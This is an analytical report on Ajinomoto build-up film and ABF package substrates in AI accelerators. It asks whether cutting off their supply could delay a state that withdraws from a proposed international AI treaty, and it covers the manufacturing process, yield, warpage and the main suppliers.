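# Build-up film and package substrates as chokepoints in AI accelerator production

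## What is build-up film, and what does it have to do with an AI treaty?

Build-up film is a thin sheet of resin that insulates the copper layers inside a package substrate, the small multilayer board that carries a processor chip and connects it to a computer's main circuit board. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for the seasoning MSG, holds more than 95 percent of the market, according to TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material*. Its product, Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), is a silica-filled epoxy film. It goes into substrates for ordinary computer processors and for AI accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, which are processor packages built to train or run AI models.

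Proposals for an international treaty to limit AI rely heavily on controlling hardware, and build-up film looks like an obvious material to control because it has one dominant maker. If a state left such a treaty and began building up computing power, its former partners could refuse to sell it the film or the boards that contain it. Whether that would slow the state down depends on how the parts of an accelerator fit together and which parts the state would be waiting for anyway.

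### From the processor to the circuit board

The dies sit at the top of an accelerator. They are thin rectangles of silicon that a fabrication plant, or fab, patterns with circuits and cuts from a round wafer. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies next to them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies working.

Logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece, usually of silicon, with wiring far finer than any circuit board can hold. This wiring carries data between processor and memory. The leading way to assemble these pieces is CoWoS ("chip-on-wafer-on-substrate"), a process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that today's leading AI chips rely on it. The name describes the stack from top to bottom, with chips on a wafer of interposers and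 each interposer on a package substrate.

The contacts under a chip, called bumps, are tiny and close together, while the solder balls that join a package to a printed circuit board are much larger and farther apart. The package substrate sits between them, and its many layers fan the connections out from the narrower spacing to the wider one, according to the Polymer Innovation Blog, a trade site on electronic materials. The same layers carry power up to the dies. The printed circuit board links the accelerator to the rest of the server.

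A substrate has a core, which is a stiff sheet of woven glass cloth and resin. The manufacturer adds build-up layers to both faces of the core. Each is a layer of film with copper wiring and small holes, called microvias, that connect it to the next layer. The film contains no glass cloth because a laser drills cleanly through plain resin. The Polymer Innovation Blog describes a simple substrate with one build-up layer on each side of a four-layer core (the trade writes this as 1+4+1), and another substrate with four on each side. Accelerators need large substrates with many build-up layers.

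Large packages tend to bend, or warp, because resin expands more than silicon when heated. Warpage and wiring faults lower the yield, which is the share of units that work. A new material, supplier or plant must also pass qualification, a series of trials and reliability tests, before its output goes into products. How quickly a company can enter this business depends more on yield and qualification than on the basic recipe.

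### The film and the board

People in the industry often say "ABF" when they mean the board made with it, but the difference matters for any embargo. ABF is a chemical product that comes in sheets or rolls, between 10 and 100 micrometres thick. An ABF substrate, also called an FC-BGA substrate, is a manufactured board whose build-up layers contain ABF. Ajinomoto makes the film. Other companies make the boards, led by Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reports that Taiwan has overtaken Japan in ABF substrates.

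The film replaced an insulating ink that board makers used to apply. Ajinomoto Health & Nutrition, an Ajinomoto group company, says that applying and drying the ink slowed production and attracted impurities. A maker of computer processors asked the group for a film in 1996. SHMJ (2022), Japan's semiconductor history museum, dates the product to 1999. A substitute has to meet all the requirements the museum lists for the film: stick firmly to copper, have a low dielectric constant (a measure of how far an insulator slows and weakens signals), withstand the 260 to 280°C that lead-free solder requires, and give a flat surface under a low-pressure press.

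A state that can still buy film but not finished substrates would need factories, equipment and enough practice to reach an acceptable yield. A state that has substrate factories but no film would need a chemical formulation that behaves like ABF in those factories, and its customers would then have to qualify the new film. Refusing to sell a state film therefore also hurts its own substrate makers, while refusing to sell it finished substrates leaves them free to expand.

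Build-up film and package substrates are a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI counts the substrate among "auxiliary" components, together with power delivery and other small items. By late 2025 this group accounted for 9 percent of component spending on AI chips, against 63 percent for memory. A missing substrate can still hold up dies worth far more, but a government that badly wants accelerators could pay many times the normal price for film or substrates without adding much to its total bill.

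### What treaty drafts would control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computing work). States would move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use.

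Article VI of the draft covers new chips, which would otherwise escape this system. It provides for monitoring chip production facilities and "key inputs to chip production", and for tracking each chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. A plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track its output. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because few firms are involved. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The researchers suggest starting with HBM, logic dies, inputs such as EUV machines, and later production steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly. A version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same list.

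A particular concern behind the draft agreement is that a state could join, build up a chip supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraw. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a fab can keep producing them for many, so the draft treats chips and chipmaking equipment differently. Sales of AI chips between members are presumed approved, while sales of chipmaking equipment need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw. Sales of either to states outside the agreement are presumed denied. The Council may also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips to prevent any member from gathering enough spare capacity for a quick exit.

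This draft of the treaty mentions neither package substrates nor build-up film. Its wording on monitoring is broad enough to cover them, since film is plainly an input to chip production. Its wording on trade is narrower. It covers chips and "AI chip manufacturing equipment", which the draft defines as equipment to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. That definition includes a machine that mounts dies on a substrate, but it excludes film, which is a material, and bare substrates, which are components. A member could therefore, without breaking the article on production, sell either one to a state that had withdrawn from the treaty, though one sentence in an annex could fix this.

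Other proposals also seem to overlook substrates, although the evidence for them is less direct. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's, into categories. Six of the eight would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and two would put export controls on fab equipment. No category covers packaging materials. The categories are broad, so one of the other drafts may mention substrates in passing, but the survey suggests that none makes them a separate target. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a halt to new chips is feasible because the world has only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities, HBM producers and EUV suppliers, but they do not mention the substrates that the packaging facilities depend on.

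Publications on packaging have paid more attention to build-up film. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) calls total US dependence on foreign substrate material, particularly ABF substrates, a major bottleneck. Low market concentration can't explain why build-up film is omitted elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the AI supply chain, gives advanced packaging a concentration score of 8,100, based on TSMC's share of roughly 90 percent. If the index squares each firm's percentage share, as that figure implies, Ajinomoto's share of build-up film would score above 9,000.

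A likelier reason is that the drafts mostly aim to catch secret violations, and monitoring film would help little with that. Inspectors can identify an AI chip by its large memory and specialised circuits, but a roll of film looks the same whether it will end up under an accelerator or a laptop processor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base their scheme for new chips on the fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced ones, and they don't address enforcement. If a state withdraws openly, inspectors have nothing left to detect, and the remaining members need a way to slow it down. Withholding film might be worthwhile for that purpose, even though film is useless for tracking chips.

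Another advantage of supply controls is that they already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. The paper also warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, on which hardware controls depend, may not last much longer than that.

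### Withdrawal, cut-off and breakout time

This report considers a state with some working fabs that leaves the treaty and starts to produce and install its own accelerators. This is the withdrawing state, and its production and installation of accelerators after it leaves is the buildup. Supplier states or companies respond with a cut-off, refusing to sell it film, substrates or the inputs to either. China is the obvious example of a withdrawing state, since it would have to be a founding member of any serious agreement and, as Scher and colleagues note, has an emerging chip supply chain of its own. Japan would be a bad example because the film comes from there.

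Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It should therefore have no fabs left when it withdraws. But Scher and colleagues concede that barriers of this kind are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A state determined enough to leave would probably keep its fabs, and it could also stockpile film during the notice period.

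Here, breakout time means the time from withdrawal to a working AI training cluster of a stated size. This is narrower than the definition Scher and colleagues use, which runs from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence until it succeeds, and so depends on algorithms and luck as much as on hardware. By their figures, 1,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. A state that kept a few thousand old accelerators could therefore break the treaty's limit without a single new substrate. Cutting off supply can only affect clusters larger than the state's existing stock allows.

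Researchers disagree about how much delay would be worthwhile. Scher and Thiergart think verification and enforcement should aim to make violations require vastly more resources, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, though they accept that weaker measures can help in combination. Finke (2026) sets a far lower standard in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommending a four-month notice period so that the other signatories have time to stay ahead of a rival that has just acquired the necessary chips. By that standard, even a six-month delay would be valuable.

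### The last input to arrive

An accelerator is useless until every part of it is present, and a cluster also needs a building, power and cooling. Suppose the state wants a cluster of N accelerators. For each input, take the month after withdrawal by which the state has enough of it for all N. Leaving aside the time for final assembly, the breakout time is the latest of these dates:

T(N) = max(T_logic, T_memory, T_packaging, T_substrate, T_data centre)

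To a first approximation, a cut-off increases only T_substrate. It delays the buildup only if substrates become the last input to arrive, and the delay is the time between their arrival and when the last input would have arrived without the cut-off. Suppose, for illustration, that the state needs 24 months to obtain memory, three months to obtain substrates under open trade, and less than 24 months for everything else. If a cut-off raises the time for substrates to 20 months, they arrive 17 months later, but the cluster is not delayed because memory still arrives last. If the cut-off raises it to 36 months, substrates arrive 33 months later and the cluster is delayed by 12 months.

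Accelerators need logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging, and a shortage of any one of them can hold back production. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the scarce item from late 2024 to early 2025. More logic wafers alone would have done little for the four largest designers of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI found that they used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic output.

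The formula is a simplification. It leaves out two effects that would make a cut-off somewhat more harmful. The inputs compete for the same engineers and money, so a crash programme for substrates could slow work on memory. Bad boards also waste good dies, because when a finished package fails, its logic and memory are usually scrapped too.

The time it takes to build a data centre limits how soon a state could use new accelerators after withdrawing from the treaty. Finke cites about four months as the record for building a frontier data centre, and 12 months as the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site. If a state began building a one-gigawatt site on the day it withdrew, and found or made enough substrates within the year, the cut-off would not delay it.

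The other inputs can take much longer to replace than film. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world had decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Cutting off film would hardly matter then, because the state would have years to develop its own while it waited for fabs. A cut-off has the best chance of working under a looser treaty that leaves a state with fabs able to make logic dies and memory soon after it withdraws, but no boards to mount them on.

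## How is an ABF substrate made, and why are large ones hard?

A state that had dies but no substrates would have to make its own. The general method has been public since IBM's laboratory in Yasu, Japan, announced it in 1991, and textbooks such as Tong, Lai and Wong's *Advanced Flip Chip Packaging* cover it. A manufacturer presses film onto a core, drills holes in the film with a laser, plates copper wiring on top, and repeats these steps until the substrate has enough layers. The hard part is doing this as many as nine times on each face of a substrate ten centimetres across, with lines about a tenth as wide as a hair, without a single fatal defect.

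### The film and its grades

ABF consists mainly of epoxy resin, a hardener and a filler of tiny, glassy silica particles. When the film is heated, the hardener links the resin's molecules into a rigid network that will not melt again. Ajinomoto ships the film before this reaction has gone far, so it can still soften and flow around copper lines before it sets.

The filler is there mainly to reduce thermal expansion. Engineers measure expansion in parts per million (ppm) per degree. At 1 ppm, a one-metre piece grows by one micrometre (µm) for each degree of heating. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) simulates an advanced package using 2.6 ppm for silicon, 17 for copper and 25 for solder. An early grade of ABF called GX3 expanded by 60 ppm. Its successor GX13, which the Polymer Innovation Blog dates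 to 2005, became the industry's standard film. It expanded less, by 46 ppm, mainly because it had more filler.

Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, the group company that makes the film, published figures for four later grades in a brochure, *"Ajinomoto Build-up Film" (ABF)* (2021):

| Grade | Thermal expansion, 30–150°C (ppm per degree) | Glass transition (°C) | Dielectric constant at 5.8 GHz | Loss factor at 5.8 GHz |
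|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX92 | 39 | 168 | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| GX-T31 | 23 | 172 | 3.4 | 0.014 |
| GZ41 | 20 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.0074 |
| GL | 20 | 171 | 3.3 | 0.0044 |

The glass transition is the temperature above which the cured resin softens and expands much more per degree. It is below 200°C for all four grades, while lead-free soldering heats the board to about 260°C. The table's expansion figures only go up to 150°C, so the film expands more during assembly than they indicate.

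GX-T31 expands less than GX13 and has a slightly higher dielectric constant, which the Polymer Innovation Blog takes as a sign of more filler. It is also stiffer and absorbs only about half as much water, which can force the resin away from the copper during soldering. GL expands about as much as GX-T31, but its loss factor is less than a third as high. Extra silica can hardly explain that, so Ajinomoto presumably changed the resin or the hardener. A competitor that knew how much silica to add would still have more work to do to match GL.

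The loss factor determines how much of a signal's energy turns into heat in the insulator. For a given length of wiring, this loss is proportional to f × √Dk × Df, where f is the signal's frequency, Dk the dielectric constant and Df the loss factor. On a 5 cm line at 5.8 GHz, GX92 would absorb about 18 percent of the signal's power and GL about 5 percent. Accelerators send data at much higher frequencies, where the gap is wider.

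A substitute film also needs nearly the same dielectric constant (Dk) as the film it replaces. Designers choose the line width and film thickness to give each line an impedance of 50 ohms, which matches the circuits in the chip. Impedance is proportional to 1/√Dk, so switching from a film with a Dk of 3.3 to one with a Dk of 3.8 without changing the design would lower the impedance of every line by about 7 percent.

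Copper sticks poorly to smooth epoxy, so manufacturers etch microscopic pits into the film's surface to anchor the plated copper. On ordinary GX13, the average roughness was 600 to 700 nanometres, and peeling off a strip of copper one centimetre wide took a force of 0.7 to 0.8 kilograms. The usual minimum for ordinary circuit boards is above 1 kilogram. A smoother version of the film had a roughness of 300 to 400 nanometres and held the copper slightly less well. A newer plating process for low-loss films achieves a roughness of about 80 nanometres, and peeling off the copper still takes 0.66 kilograms.

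Smoothness matters because high-frequency current flows only in a thin layer at a conductor's surface. At 10 GHz that layer is about 0.7 µm deep in copper, roughly equal to the average roughness of GX13, so the current follows the pits in the surface. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno calls low loss and a smoother surface the key to better transmission.

### The semi-additive process

Substrate makers use a semi-additive process, growing most of the copper only where the wiring should be. Makers of ordinary circuit boards instead start with a full sheet of copper and etch away everything except the wiring, but the liquid also etches sideways, which spoils very narrow lines.

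Manufacturers begin by drilling holes through a large panel of core material, usually with bits 100 to 200 µm wide, and plating their walls with copper. They then plug the holes with silica-filled resin and cap the plugs with copper so that a microvia can sit directly on top. These through-holes connect the two faces of the core, but they can't be as close together as the bumps under a chip, so most of the fine wiring has to run on the chip's side.

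A vacuum laminator then presses film onto both faces. The resin must fill every gap between the copper lines without trapping air. The laminator uses low pressure because the film has no glass cloth to hold the resin in place, and the high pressure of an ordinary circuit-board press would squeeze it out unevenly. To fill the gaps at low pressure, the film has to become very runny when warm. An oven then cures the film about halfway, because fully curing it at this point would make the surface harder to roughen later.

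A laser drills the microvias. *半導体の高機能化を支えるパッケージング技術の動向と課題*, a talk from the Japanese substrate maker Shinko Electric (Katagiri, 2026), gives hole diameters of 40 to 50 µm for carbon dioxide lasers and 7 to 10 µm for ultraviolet lasers. MKS's *Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) ICP Applications* gives examples of 60 µm holes in the GL102 grade of film and 50 µm holes in GX102. A carbon dioxide laser needs two to five pulses to get through 35 µm of film, and an ultraviolet laser needs about ten. Designers commonly limit a hole's depth to about 0.7 times its width because deeper holes take longer to plate well, so a 35 µm film needs a hole about 50 µm wide.

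The laser leaves a smear of charred resin at the bottom of each hole. I-Connect007's *Metallization for Semi-Additive Processing of Build-Up Dielectric Materials, Part I* describes how manufacturers remove it in three baths. The first swells the resin, the second attacks it with permanganate, and the last neutralises the permanganate. The same baths etch the pits in the surface that hold the copper, so they have to clean the holes without making the surface too rough. The right strength and timing depend on the resin, which is one reason a substrate maker can't simply load a different film into its machines.

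A chemical bath, which needs no electric current, then deposits a thin seed layer of copper over the whole surface and the inside of the holes. The seed must cover the corner at the bottom of each hole, where resin meets copper, because a gap there can later open into a crack.

The manufacturer covers the seed with a light-sensitive coating called resist, exposes the wiring pattern on it, and washes out the resist wherever copper should go. An electric current then deposits copper in the open channels and holes. Additives in the bath slow copper growth on flat surfaces and speed it up inside the holes so they fill completely. The manufacturer strips the remaining resist and briefly etches the panel to remove the exposed seed between the lines. The film then finishes curing in an oven.

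The final etch also narrows the lines, so they have to be plated wider than their final width. To end up with 25 µm lines and spaces, one manufacturer plated lines 28.5 µm wide, with strips of resist 21.5 µm wide between them. With the same 3.5 µm allowance, 5 µm lines and spaces would need strips of resist only 1.5 µm wide, which would easily collapse. Finer wiring therefore needs a shorter etch, and a rough film prevents that because copper at the bottom of deep pits takes longer to remove. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno shows 5 µm lines and spaces that it made with this process.

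Before adding more film, the manufacturer roughens the new copper lines so that the next layer will stick to them. Stresses inside a substrate are much higher than in an ordinary circuit board, and a weak bond can start a crack as the substrate heats and cools in use. The cycle then repeats on both faces. Katagiri shows a 9-2-9 substrate, which has nine build-up layers on each side, so its panel goes through the cycle nine times.

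After the last layer, the manufacturer applies solder mask, a protective resin with openings over the contact pads. A common finish for the pads is 5 to 7 µm of nickel under about 0.5 µm of gold. The manufacturer prints solder onto the pads that will meet the chip, cuts the panel into individual substrates, and probes each one for broken connections and short circuits.

No layer can start until the one beneath it is complete. At an illustrative three days per cycle, a 9-2-9 board would spend 27 days in the build-up stage. This slows learning, because an engineer who changed a bath to improve the first layer would wait almost a month to see the effect on finished boards.

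### Layers, area and yield

The number of layers depends on how many lines fit between two bumps. Suppose the bumps are 150 µm apart, center to center, and each pad is 75 µm wide, leaving a 75 µm gap. With lines and spaces of 25 µm, only one line fits through the gap. Four fit at 8 µm, and twelve at 3 µm. Katagiri shows wiring shrinking from 10 µm lines with 12 µm spaces to 2 µm lines and spaces, and says finer circuits are needed to limit the area and the number of layers.

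Substrates are getting harder to make because the copper bumps under large dies are getting closer together. A roadmap from IEEE, the engineers' association, gives their spacing as 120 µm in 2018 and 100 µm in 2025, and projects 80 µm in 2034. Fewer lines fit through the narrower gaps, so substrate makers need finer wiring to avoid adding layers.

Larger boards reduce output even when none are defective, because fewer fit on a panel. Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, reports Meritz Securities figures showing that a 515 by 515 mm panel yields 270 boards of 830 mm² but only 20 of 10,000 mm². Most of the drop comes from the larger board's area, which is 12 times greater. The rest comes from waste around the edges, as the small boards cover 84 percent of the panel and the large ones 75 percent. Twenty-five squares of 100 by 100 mm would fit, but they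 would leave just 15 mm across the panel for margins and cuts.

Song reports that substrates for the next generation of AI chips, such as Nvidia's Feynman (due in 2028), should have three to five times the area of those for products released in 2026.

Every added layer is also another chance to ruin the board. A serious fault in one layer usually condemns the whole board, because the layers above bury it. If a board has n layers and each has a probability y of being good, the yield is

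Y = yⁿ

A 9-2-9 board has 18 build-up layers. If 99 percent of layers are good, 83 percent of boards are good (0.99^18). At 97 percent per layer, the share of good boards falls to 58 percent, and at 90 percent, to 15 percent. This illustrative calculation assumes that faults occur independently and ignores losses in the core and in finishing.

Each layer of a larger board has a lower yield. If faults are scattered at random, the probability that a layer has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of faults per unit of area and A is the area of the board. If two factories make 18-layer boards of 10,000 mm² with yields of 83 and 58 percent, the same fault densities would give them yields of 98.5 and 95.5 percent on boards of 830 mm². The two factories look almost equally good on small boards, so a company's record with substrates for laptop processors is weak evidence that it can make them for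 accelerators.

Real faults are not perfectly random, but makers of large circuit boards see the same effect. PCB007 Magazine quotes an engineer at the board maker Wus as saying that when a panel holds only two boards, one broken connection in a buried layer of one board adds 50 percent to the cost of materials.

Of the 20 large boards on the Meritz panel, the better factory would get about 17 good ones and the weaker factory about 12. The weaker factory would need 44 percent more panels, film and machine time to match the better one's output. Since substrates are cheap next to dies, a withdrawing state might well accept this, provided it had enough film and machines and caught the bad boards before mounting dies on them.

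Electrical testing doesn't catch every bad board. At the bottom of a microvia, the crystal grains of the new copper should grow out of those in the copper below. If a trace of oxide or resin gets in the way, the two pieces of metal merely touch. Such a joint can pass an electrical test and then separate when the board heats up, because the surrounding resin expands more than copper. Manufacturers look for these weak joints by heating and cooling sample boards many times, which is partly why qualification is slow.

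### Warpage

A substrate can also be too warped to use, even if its wiring is perfect. *WarPGNN* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines warpage as the difference between the largest and smallest vertical displacement across a package.

When an assembler solders silicon to a substrate, the solder sets at a little over 200°C and locks the two together. An organic substrate as a whole expands at roughly the same rate as copper, which is 17 ppm per °C, compared with 2.6 ppm per °C for silicon. Over a 50 mm interposer and 200 degrees of cooling, the substrate therefore shrinks about 0.14 mm more than the silicon would. The joints stop it from sliding under the silicon as it shrinks, so the package bends until its middle is higher than its corners.

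Larger packages bow much more. If a square package bends with a constant curvature κ, its centre stands above the middle of its edges by about κL²/8, where L is the length of a side, so the bow grows with the square of the length. A package that bowed by 20 µm at 29 mm across, the size of the small board in the Meritz figures, would bow by 240 µm at 100 mm. This estimate overstates the problem somewhat, since most of the bending happens under the silicon and large boards can have thicker cores. Still, the margin is narrow. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) sets a limit of 150 µm for its designs.

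A bare substrate can warp too if its two faces don't match, so manufacturers put the same number of build-up layers on the back as on the front, although the back needs less wiring. In a 9-2-9 board, some of the nine back layers are there mainly to keep the board flat, but each still uses film and can contain a fault.

Warpage causes problems during assembly, when the package is heated and cooled several times and changes shape each time. Solder may not reach its pad where the gap between the package and circuit board is too wide, which leaves the connection open. Molten solder can also spread sideways and join two neighbouring contacts where the gap is too narrow. Huettis, Ameen and colleagues at Intel write that larger packages for AI are pushing the limits of existing methods for soldering packages to motherboards, and that yields have fallen. They tried solder balls of several diameters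 under the same package so that it could tolerate more warpage.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. IEEE's *Importance of Integrated Electrical and Thermo-Mechanical Co-optimization for Future Package Designs* lists a thicker core, materials that expand less, wider spacing between solder balls, and larger balls. A thicker core is stiffer but lengthens the power path to the chip. Soldering tolerates more error with wider spacing, but the same number of connections then requires a larger package, which bends more. Katagiri also lists the stiffness of large substrates among the industry's problems and suggests reinforcing them with new materials such as glass cores.

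New substrate makers will find it harder to learn to control warpage than to improve yield. They can find wiring faults by building substrates and testing them, which uses some film, copper and time. To learn how a substrate bends in use, they have to work with an assembler that mounts silicon on it, because the bending depends on the whole stack of materials and how the assembler heats it. Early trials can use blank silicon, but the final ones risk damaging working dies and memory.

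## Who makes the film and the substrates, and how tight is supply?

Large substrates are so hard to make that few companies try. A handful of firms, most of them in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, make nearly all the world's ABF substrates, and Ajinomoto sells film to all of them. In 2026 the substrate makers could not make enough for the companies building AI data centres. The shortage is a rough indication of which part of the supply chain runs out first when demand jumps.

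### Ajinomoto

Lee (2026), in *아지노모토 ①버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다*, traces Ajinomoto's build-up film to a seasoning by-product that the company had almost thrown away. Development began in 1996, and Intel adopted the film in 1999. Shigeo Nakamura, a key member of the development team, is now Ajinomoto's chief executive, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026).

Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a digest of a company briefing, links Ajinomoto's market share of over 95 percent to early work with customers. Ajinomoto works with substrate makers and chip companies to develop versions of the film for individual customers. A competitor would therefore have to match a family of films, several of them designed for products not yet on sale.

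Ajinomoto makes only the varnish, a liquid mixture of resin, hardener, silica and solvent whose recipe is most of what a competitor would want to know. Contractors do the rest, which for this kind of film means coating the varnish onto a plastic carrier, drying it and cutting the film to size.

Contracting out these steps makes expansion cheap. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a Nikkei report that Ajinomoto would spend at least ¥25 billion (about $166 million) by 2030 to raise ABF capacity by 50 percent. TrendForce adds that Ajinomoto had already spent about that much over two years, while Quartr gives ¥25 billion as the total for 2023 to 2030. On either account, expanding the world's film capacity by half costs less than building one large substrate factory.

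Ajinomoto Fine-Techno has two production sites, one at its headquarters in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, and one in Gunma Prefecture, where an automated plant started up in 2025 and will gain equipment in phases until 2030. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that construction of a third site, in Kani, Gifu Prefecture, should start in 2028 and production in 2032. Nakamura has said the company could open that plant earlier if customers needed it. Since all three sites are in Japan, the Japanese government could stop exports of the film without help from any other state.

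The company also has unused capacity. According to Quartr, it could raise production by moving from one shift to several. A second shift would in principle double the output of the same machines, but the gain would be smaller if the contractors already run their coating lines day and night, or if resin or silica ran short.

Ajinomoto's electronic materials business, mainly ABF, brought in ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026. By TrendForce's figures, the business accounts for 6 percent of the group's sales but 30 percent of its operating profit. If a government told Ajinomoto to drop a large customer, the company would lose some of its most profitable business.

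### The substrate makers

Substrates are a much bigger business than film. I-Connect007, citing Taiwan's circuit board association and a Taiwanese research institute, puts ABF substrate sales at $7.72 billion in 2025, up 18.6 percent from 2024. Ajinomoto's sales of electronic materials, which include products other than film, equal about 9 percent of that at 150 yen to the dollar, so film probably makes up less than a tenth of the price of a typical substrate.

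Companies headquartered in Taiwan held 41.3 percent of the ABF substrate market in 2025, the largest share of any country or region. The main ones are Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. Other makers include Ibiden and Shinko Electric of Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea, and AT&S of Austria. GII's market research listing *全球ABF(味之素積層製造膜)基板市場* also names Kyocera and Toppan of Japan and estimates that the seven largest makers took about 85 percent of revenue in 2024.

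These shares cover all ABF substrates, the most common of which, according to GII, are boards of four to eight layers, mostly for PCs. Ibiden matters far more in AI servers, where it is believed to hold more than half the market for high-performance substrates, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates*. Its customers include Nvidia and Intel.

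Ibiden makes its AI substrates in Gifu Prefecture, where its Ono plant opened in October 2025. According to Envalith, a site that summarises company filings, Ibiden's Philippine factory is its main base for ordinary server and PC substrates.

The company announced one expansion after another in 2026:

| Announced | Investment | Purpose | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | ¥500 billion | AI and high-performance server substrates at the Gama and Ono plants | In stages from fiscal 2027 |
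| 29 October | ¥151 billion | Mainly substrates for server CPUs, including Intel's | 2029 |
| 30 November | ¥171.5 billion | GPU substrates at Ono | Fiscal 2030 |
| 30 November | About ¥2 trillion | Four new buildings in the town of Ono | 2030 or later |

The February plan would raise Ibiden's capacity for AI server substrates, measured by area, to about 2.5 times its 2026 level by fiscal 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, LG Innotek Ramp Up AI Substrate Capacity* (2026). Customers are bearing part of the cost and paying in advance, Park (2026) reports in *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설*. Chiang (2026) covers the October investment in *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*, and Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026) covers the GPU substrate investment.

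The ¥2 trillion figure is much less certain than the other sums. It comes from the company president's remark that each building would need about ¥500 billion, and Ibiden has so far signed only a basic agreement with the town to acquire the land. Morningstar's *Ibiden Shares Jump on Over $1 Billion Chip-Packaging Investment Plan* (2026) quotes a Nomura analyst who had expected a smaller investment.

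TrendForce reports that Unimicron also raised its 2026 investment budget, from NT$34 billion to more than NT$53.7 billion, with at least 80 percent of the increase going to ABF substrates. Its customers have signed supply agreements of three to seven years, most of them for five, according to a media report reposted by AI Gossip (2026), an investors' account. Unimicron expected AI customers to provide 60 percent of its substrate revenue in 2026 and expected their advance payments to help fund new capacity.

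Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes substrates in South Korea (Busan and Sejong) and Vietnam, and supplies Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Chen and Hsiao report in *Semco's 2026 ABF capacity is fully booked* that the company's 2026 capacity was almost fully booked, and they also list Tesla, Apple and Broadcom among the buyers. LG Innotek, another South Korean company, was only beginning to earn significant revenue from substrates for PC processors in the second half of 2026, and was still discussing AI substrates with Intel and Broadcom.

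Wang (2026) writes in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals* that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have secured ABF capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030.

With so much capacity under contract, a state that began a buildup in 2027 would struggle to buy large substrates even without a cut-off. A cut-off would also cost substrate makers little, because they could sell the same capacity to the next customer in the queue. But if Ajinomoto really has spare output, most of the film it refused to sell to one state would go unsold.

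A substrate plant's location could matter as much as its ownership. AT&S has substrate plants in Austria, Malaysia and Chongqing, in western China. If China were the withdrawing state, it could take over the Chongqing plant and its machines, but it would still need film to run the plant.

### Can only two companies make the largest boards?

People in the industry often say that only Ibiden and Unimicron can make the largest substrates at a good yield. If so, cutting off the supply of finished boards would require the cooperation of just two companies and two governments.

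The evidence for Ibiden's leading position is strong. Its share of the AI server market suggests that chip designers prefer it for their most difficult substrates, and they are helping to pay for its factories. The evidence for ranking Unimicron beside it is weaker. DIGITIMES reported, apparently in 2024, that Unimicron's yields on high-end ABF substrates were still below Ibiden's. That was before the latest round of investment, so the gap may have narrowed.

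Unimicron is developing a newer kind of substrate for EMIB, an Intel packaging method that embeds small pieces of silicon in the substrate to connect neighbouring dies. It plans to begin mass production in 2027 with a yield target of only 50 percent, according to TrendForce. If commercial customers will accept that yield at first, a government in a hurry would certainly accept it too.

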